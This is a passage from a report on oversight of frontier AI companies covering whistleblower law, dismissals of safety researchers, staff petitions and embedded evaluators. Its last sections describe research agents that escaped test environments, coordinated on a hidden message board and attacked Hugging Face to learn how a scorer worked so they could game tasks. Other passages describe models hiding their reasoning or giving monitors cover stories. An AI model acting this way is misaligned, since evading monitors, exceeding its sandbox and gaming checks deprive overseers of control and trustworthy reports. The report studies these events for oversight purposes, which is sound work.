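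Informed people can also disagree about what counts as a violation. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she could be wrong and still be protected. But she has to decide whether to rely on that protection before any court has ruled on what the framework means.

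### Europe's rules and the bill in Congress

If Ruth worked in Paris, she would have more ways to object. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It would let her go to a regulator without first reporting internally. She could also go to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, normally within three months, or if she had reasonable grounds to believe the public was in imminent danger. If Larkfield then dismissed her, it would have to prove it had other good grounds.

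The directive also protects outside specialists who work for a company under contract. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and clear protections for whistleblowers.

The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. Ruth could report from San Francisco, but the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it probably wouldn't protect her if Larkfield dismissed her in California.

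In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress has not passed it, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force for AI Act breaches | A bill |
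| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and directors | Employees and contractors |
| Which concerns count | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could allow theft of the technology |
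| Whom they may tell | Superiors, colleagues with power to investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the press | Superiors, federal authorities, Congress |
| What retaliation costs the employer | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation, and penalties that each country sets (up to €1 million in Spain) | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

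### A serious danger that breaks no law

Suppose instead that Ruth is worried about how Larkfield builds its models. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Larkfield wants to switch to a design that does more of its reasoning without writing it out. Ruth thinks that within two years nobody at the company will be able to tell what its models are planning.

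She may well be right, but no American law requires a model to write down its reasoning. She also can't easily show a "specific and substantial danger", because the harm depends on later models and on other safeguards failing. SB 53 therefore might not protect her, even though she is a covered employee. The federal bill would help only a little, because it too requires the danger to be specific. Her position is somewhat better in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignored a risk like this one might be breaking the law.

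A legislature could close much of this gap in protection by covering any employee who, in good faith, tells one designated office about a serious risk, even if the employee can't cite a law or a number of deaths. Companies would reasonably object that this invites reports about every technical disagreement, and the office would need staff who can tell whether a design is bad or just unpopular. But a mistaken report does fairly little harm if the office keeps it confidential.

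### Dismissals and exit terms before 2026

Google's disputes with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, predate these AI laws. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google announced it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Her managers said the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review.

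Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she reportedly used a program to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. The accusation may be accurate, but an employee who thinks her company is mistreating a critic will want to keep evidence, and collecting it can give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

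OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported at the time that he said he had given up equity to be free to criticise OpenAI. He said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

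Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, had not known about them, and had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back such shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. In June, a group of current and former employees called on all AI companies to drop such terms, as Public Citizen noted.

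OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the shares of former employees who criticized the company. OpenAI withdrew those terms because a reporter had seen them, and no internal procedure seems to have made it do so earlier. The threat also discouraged criticism without being carried out, since a former employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares had a strong reason to keep quiet. Anyone assessing a developer should therefore ask for its exit agreements as well as its policy on retaliation.

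### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had helped popularise "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

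The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR with its investigation under contract. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

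Balesni and Korbak believe that OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave him, only verbally, was how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He suspects the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first.

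OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that almost a year earlier she had asked the company to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information.

OpenAI maintains that the three researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and denies that OpenAI has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with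 an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The dismissals, the phone inspections and the disappearing messages are reasonably well established. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source. Nobody has shown that OpenAI acted because of their opinions, either. The choice of people is consistent with both rule-breaking and opinions as the reason, because the employees who dealt most with outside evaluators had the most opportunity to break rules about outside contact, and were also the most inconvenient to a company that wanted less of that contact.

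OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable, and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. This is some evidence against a purge, but as Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI later announced a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. This is better evidence, because the three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such work.

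SB 53 would not easily settle the dispute. It doesn't protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients. It might protect Balesni's discussion of his proposal with a senior executive, if a court accepted that he was reporting a specific danger rather than arguing about research policy. To succeed, a claim would also need a link between that discussion and his dismissal. Even an unsuccessful claim might force OpenAI to produce the evidence it has so far kept to itself.

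The dismissals can silence other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but the fear is plausible because staff who can't find out which rule the three broke can't be sure of obeying it. State attorneys general had asked OpenAI in August to protect its employees from retaliation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but they didn't say in their letter what OpenAI would have to prove if it dismissed an employee.

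### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival that learned how OpenAI built Astra could copy years of expensive work. Spies also want these secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a Saudi man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Some secrets are dangerous in themselves, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a pathogen. And a company can't run a security system if each employee decides which rules apply to her. If one well-meaning researcher is allowed to use disappearing messages with an outsider, a spy on the same team can do it too, and investigators won't be able to tell them apart.

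Anthropic shares some of this concern. In October it agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, but it excluded model architectures, the internal designs that OpenAI was trying to protect.

These arguments justify restricting where information goes, but not keeping it from a regulator who can protect it. SB 53's exemption from the public records law addresses much of the worry about leaks from the state. The arguments also don't explain why OpenAI couldn't give three employees it was dismissing a written account of what they had done. The company may have had legal reasons to keep the details from the public, but those reasons hardly apply to the employees themselves.

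A company's argument for secrecy is hardest to assess when the secret is also the safety problem. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning unreadable, an employee can't properly explain her concern without describing the architecture. A rule against discussing designs with outsiders therefore stops her from getting an outside opinion on the danger. The company could resolve this by naming one or two outside experts, bound by confidentiality, with whom staff may discuss anything.

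Clear rules in advance would help both employees and companies. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. A short written policy could list the approved people, apps and subjects, and let an employee get a ruling within a day. A company that dismissed someone for breaking the policy could then cite the rule she broke. An outsider can also check whether a company enforces its rules evenly. If it dismisses employees who talk to evaluators but keeps those who leak flattering news about a model, it is protecting its reputation more than its secrets.

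### Whether internal reporting works

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) obtained records of more than a million reports that employees of publicly traded American companies made through hotlines run by one large provider. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average company and one with fairly heavy use, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the following three years.

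This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company probably encourages its staff to speak up and also breaks fewer laws, so good management could explain both. The figures could also understate the benefit of hotlines, because a company with more wrongdoing has more to report. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, such as a law that required some companies to open a hotline and exempted similar ones.

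The study also applies only loosely to Ruth's problem. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or false accounts, where a company can look up the rule and often has a financial reason to act before somebody sues. Larkfield's leaders already know about the pathogen result and disagree with Ruth about how much it matters, so a hotline report would help only if it reached someone who could overrule them.

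Even so, employees have a strong reason to prefer an internal channel if it works. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. The figure may overstate the risk in a typical case because these scandals were well publicised, but a frontier AI release would also be well publicised.

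The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. If reports at OpenAI fall after October 2026, its models may have become safer, or its staff may have become more afraid to report. It would help to know what share of employees who report give their names, since frightened employees tend to report anonymously or not at all, and how many still work there a year later. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of the reports the office reviews, starting in January 2027. The totals won't show how many employees considered reporting and decided against it, so a company that wants to know will have to survey its staff anonymously.

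## Measure the leverage of staff who resign, petition or refuse

Employees who don't trust their company's reporting channels can resign, sign a petition, or refuse particular work. They don't need a law or a board seat to do this, but they will change a decision only if they can withhold something the company needs.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a company, a party or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Leaving is simple, but managers have to guess why people left. People who speak up can explain what is wrong, but this takes more effort and is easier to ignore. Those who feel loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, put up with more before leaving and try harder to fix things first.

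The Nigerian railways had puzzled Hirschman because they lost customers to lorries yet did not improve. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they were the first to switch, and the state covered the railways' losses. He saw the same pattern in state schools when the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones. When leaving is easy, an organisation can therefore lose its most vocal critics. Some rulers have used this deliberately. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

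AI researchers can leave easily because rival companies want to hire them. Suppose 100 of Larkfield's 400 researchers would sign a letter against a dangerous release, but only 30 of those 100 would write one or ask colleagues to sign. If 20 of those 30 leave over a year, the number who would start a letter falls by two thirds, but a staff survey would show the share who would sign falling only from 25% to 21%.

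Resignations, and the threat of them, can also strengthen protest from within. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, and Hirschman concluded in 1993 that the flight of thousands of East Germans in 1989 had encouraged protest among those who stayed.

Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organisation without escaping the harm it does. Drawing on Thomson's account of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he regretted that so few had resigned in protest. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe will face it wherever she works. That gives her a reason to stay and prevent something worse, and the reason seems stronger the worse the company behaves. But she could also leave and campaign from outside.

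### What staff can withhold

Scarce skills give staff the most direct leverage. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI relays one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown since. Standout researchers received pay packages of $5 million or more a year. The investor also concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release, since the leaders control the budget and can replace people who resign.

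People with scarce skills have much more leverage if they act together. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military work, and Bloomberg reported that Google postponed the feature. A petition would have needed far more signatures to have the same effect.

A rival employer makes the threat to leave credible, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. A company can also lose customers, recruits and political goodwill because of public attention, but staff can't control how long that attention lasts or how the public responds.

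### Google's drone contract

Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 employees, about 5% of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out weapons.

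A year later the contract had ended and the principles were still in force. Google had also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of the principles. But the Pentagon had continued Maven with other suppliers, and some of Google's leading organisers were leaving, including Meredith Whittaker in July 2019. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, under the chief executive who had made it.

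The protest began as a coalition around a single issue. It became slightly more structured when some of the same people helped organise a walkout over sexual misconduct that November, and in 2021 a few hundred employees announced a union.

### The OpenAI departures and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's safety staff won a concession by objecting to a draft policy. William Saunders, who worked on alignment there for three years, recalls that an early draft of the Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing a model known to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked whether OpenAI might sometimes want to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk. By the time Saunders wrote about this in 2024, "many or all" of the people who had spoken up had left.

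The commitment survived in a weaker form. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, after judging its own safeguards sufficient. The people who had argued for the original rule might have accepted that judgement, but few if any of them were still at the company to question it.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team preparing for AI smarter than humans, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, so OpenAI's loss of an internal critic also gave a rival a senior researcher. People who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 had founded Anthropic, so earlier resignations had already created a developer that was more cautious but also added to the competition.

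In June 2024, current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Hill counted 13 signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. According to Engadget, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against critics, to support anonymous reporting, to allow open criticism, and to drop agreements that stop employees from speaking out.

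OpenAI, which had already begun to withdraw its exit terms, replied that rigorous debate was crucial. A year later, a bill was before Congress but no new law had passed. California's SB 53 then granted some safety staff a version of the letter's first two requests. The letter may have helped legislators decide what to require, but its signatories had little leverage over the companies because many of them had already left and could no longer withhold their work.

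### Letters on military use in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse too. Within days, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. After criticism, Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal.

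In April about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. News outlets reported within days that Google had signed a classified agreement anyway.

These coalitions formed around specific issues, and neither stopped the deal it opposed. It is too early to say what will remain of them after a year, but the contrast with 2018 is already discouraging. This time, Google's staff made a similar demand of the same chief executive, but with fewer signatures and with rivals willing to take the work. The edited OpenAI contract suggests that pressure from staff and the public can still change the wording of a deal it can't prevent.

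### A letter the chief executive signed

A petition in July 2026 had a much friendlier reception. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day, 28 July, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

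Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a count of signatures by company, with workforce figures from LinkedIn that are only approximate:

| Company | Signatories | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter and that he wanted government to control the pacing tools.

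A company that endorses its critics' letter may agree with them, but it may also have noticed that the letter does not require it to do anything. The signatories asked Washington to act but did not ask their employers to. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answered that a company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its rivals. That is a serious argument, but it could excuse almost any pace until governments reach an agreement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a more demanding comment to his signature, asking the companies not to wait for government before they start designing mechanisms to slow AI.

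The endorsement also makes the signatures harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so outsiders can learn little from her signature about whether she would oppose him. Signing was better evidence of willingness to dissent at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" on the day the letter came out. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories were anonymous, which suggests some of them still saw a risk in signing.

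The wording helped to gather signatures. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours a halt, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches while signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible because it let more people sign. But the request is so vague that it is hard to tell when a company or a government has met it.

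The letter's effects are also uncertain. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) describes that summer's pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to the letter. But OpenAI attributed its own pause to the attack on Hugging Face and its security requirements. The attack came a week or two before the letter, and without a record of what the leaders would have done otherwise, an outsider can't separate the effects of the two.

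The signatories were a coalition formed around one issue, but the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* points out that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported their letter. The Review, a partisan student paper, presents this as a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Its evidence is mostly shared donors and past jobs, which are common in a small field and don't show that anyone misled the signatories. But the non-profits will still exist when the next dispute begins, even though a coalition of employees may not.

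### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on training models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

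His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he hadn't told readers what to do. He had asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" but did not say which. Two senior colleagues supported much of what he said and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

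Coxon's resignation therefore led people inside Anthropic to speak up, much as Hirschman described in East Germany. Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI four days later, though he may well have been writing it already. No public record links a particular decision at Anthropic to the resignation.

On 19 November, Coxon addressed protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the company's first day of public trading. Investors had just valued it at $1.5 trillion. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to refuse to build models that autonomously build their successors, and that he told AFP only political action would slow the companies down. Ten days before the protest, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but hesitated to give them up. After public ridicule, he pledged the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

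Others could organise around one man's resignation, but by itself it is not an opposition of either kind. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), so they may now find it easier to give up a salary and leave. But those who keep their shares also have more to lose from a scandal.

In these episodes, the actions that quickly changed a company's plans were backed by a threat. The nine engineers withheld work that Google needed, and OpenAI's staff in 2023 could all have left together. The 2026 petitions had more public support than the nine engineers did, but their signatories did not threaten to stop working.

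### The alarm of 24 November 2026

Eleven weeks after Coxon resigned, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her report, which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, suggested that Coxon's fears were common among those who stayed.

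The sources described models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning had made the models more capable, but also better at cheating to get a higher score. The most advanced ones wrote down less of their reasoning, hid it entirely, or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that models smarter than humans would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

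Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem. Others disagreed and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff also debated whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use and give customers only limited products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers saw risks in internal use too. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

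Neither company denied the report's main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training, that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said how many employees disagree with their company, or whether those employees can stop anything.

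The sourcing supports the existence of a serious internal debate better than it supports the word "many". The two companies have about 16,000 employees combined, according to the LinkedIn figures, and two dozen people would be about 0.15% of that. Some of the sources may not have worked there, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. Worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources could describe the views of colleagues who would never talk to one, and the public statements by Hubinger and Marks fit what the sources said.

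Politicians responded quickly. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, as IBTimes UK reports. A congressional hearing could replace some of the unnamed sources with named ones, but an anonymous ballot of all technical staff, run by someone outside the company, would better show how common the fear is.

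### When the critics are not a small minority

If the ballot showed that most researchers opposed a release, the company could no longer reassign the critics or wait for them to resign, because it would need them to build its next model. Each critic would also risk less by speaking if she knew how many colleagues agreed with her. Schulman gave this as a reason for signing the July letter, which he hoped would establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

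Even a majority that shares a fear can disagree about the remedy. Suppose 60 of every 100 researchers at Larkfield think its new model is too dangerous to release. Of these, 25 would keep it for internal use, 20 would delay it until better safeguards exist, and 15 would stop training new models. The other 40 would release it now. In a vote on whether to release the model now, the critics win by 60 to 40. If the chief executive instead asks everyone for their preferred plan, immediate release comes first with 40, and she can truthfully say that no other plan had as much support. The critics should therefore insist on a vote on immediate release, and argue about the next step afterwards.

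Allowing only internal use of a model is an obvious compromise that could leave the critics worse off, because the model could still help build its successor and outsiders could not examine it. Critics who accept it should also ask for limits on internal use.

Amodei and his staff may agree that the industry is moving too fast and still not slow down, because each company expects the others to continue. Better arguments won't solve that problem, but staff at several companies could help by making the same demand at the same time, so that no company has to accept it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* showed that staff at different companies can coordinate on a text, but not yet that they would refuse work together.

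### Whether automation weakens staff

A company that can replace its researchers with AI has less reason to fear losing them. Judging by the companies' own figures, this is becoming a practical concern. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

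None of these figures measures how long a company could manage without its staff. Code is only part of the work, and people still have to decide what to build and whether it works. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads, and humans still supervise that research. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies also have a commercial reason to present their models as capable.

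The effect on leverage depends on how the remaining human work fits in. Suppose AI does 80% of the work at Larkfield, and 30% of the staff walk out. If the AI can carry on without them, the company loses only 30% of the human part:

Loss = 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of total output

If a person has to direct and approve every piece of AI work, and the remaining staff can't take on more, the company loses the full 30%. The share of code that AI writes is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies.

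Automation could even give a few employees more leverage for a while, since losing a researcher who directs a hundred AI agents hurts a company more than losing one who writes her own code. But if the company needs fewer people, it can choose those least likely to object, and a walkout by ordinary engineers will matter less each year. Monitoring the agents' work may be among the last jobs to require human judgement, which would leave safety staff with some leverage unless the company automates that too.

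Employees who expect to lose leverage have a reason to use it now to secure rights that don't depend on it, since a company that badly needs its researchers this year might agree to terms it would reject in three years. The investor writing for Brookings suggests that staff could ask for a representative on the board or for a works council, an elected body that management has to consult. Staff could also ask for a contractual right to refuse work on a model that hasn't passed its safety tests.

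### Stay, leave or never join

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. The case for staying is that somebody will do the job anyway, and a worried person will do it more carefully. Insiders can test the most powerful models, improve safeguards and notice a danger before anyone else. Saunders and his colleagues could not have changed the draft framework from outside, because they would not have seen it.

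Those who advise against joining reply that a new recruit has little influence over a company's direction, and that her research may make its models more useful without making them much safer. Her presence can also reassure the public that the company is careful. A plan to stay and blow the whistle has weaknesses too, because the most sensitive information goes to senior staff and a whistleblower will probably get only one chance.

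The replacement argument also supports staying less than it first seems to. A researcher who is easy to replace has little leverage inside the company, and one who is hard to replace would slow its work by leaving. The case for staying is therefore strongest for someone whose replacement would be equally skilled but less worried about the risk, such as a safety tester who reports bad results that others might play down. It is weaker for someone who makes models more powerful, whatever her opinions about the risk.

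Saunders would leave when a company withholds information from its staff, cuts them off from power, or makes bad decisions that nobody corrects. He had planned to go quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who stayed, but OpenAI's exit agreement destroyed his remaining trust. He compares the choice to the one physicists faced on the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat left when it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Leo Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and neither man prevented the bombing.

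Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and publicly described the danger, instead of resigning or keeping silent. The company keeps their knowledge, and outsiders learn that its own experts are afraid. This works only while the company tolerates such statements, and the public may wonder why people who expect a possible catastrophe continue to work there. They can answer that more convincingly if they have said in advance what would make them leave. Saunders recommends that companies in a race write down the conditions under which they would stop. An employee can likewise write down the conditions under which they would leave, and ideally give a copy to someone outside the company.

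## Examine what evaluators inside the company may see and publish

An outsider who has a worried employee's list of conditions can seldom tell whether the company has met them, because the company controls the evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outsiders see some of that evidence. How much these embedded evaluators strengthen a check on the company depends on what they may see and publish, and on whether the company has to stop anything when they find a problem.

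### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. They give it questions or scenarios to see what it can do and whether it misbehaves, and the developer may then add safeguards or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Such a test misses what a model does during training or while the company's own staff use it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage the risk because models can be dangerous before any public release.

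For example, on 26 June 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in the company's research environment gained administrator access to one of its internal services. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing Sol. No release test would have covered the model behind most of what followed, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

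### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, and many to have no internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, an agent had also reached the internet.

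An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and on 8 July the agents set up a new board.

Each task required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but believed an automated scorer would catch them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. It gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected.

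Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

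An evaluator who could read the training records in late May would have had about six weeks to raise the alarm. But OpenAI's own team had some of the same evidence at the time, and that evidence didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests. An embedded evaluator could easily have been ignored too, unless someone with the power to stop the tests had to respond to the warning.

### What the investigators could establish

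OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them question staff.

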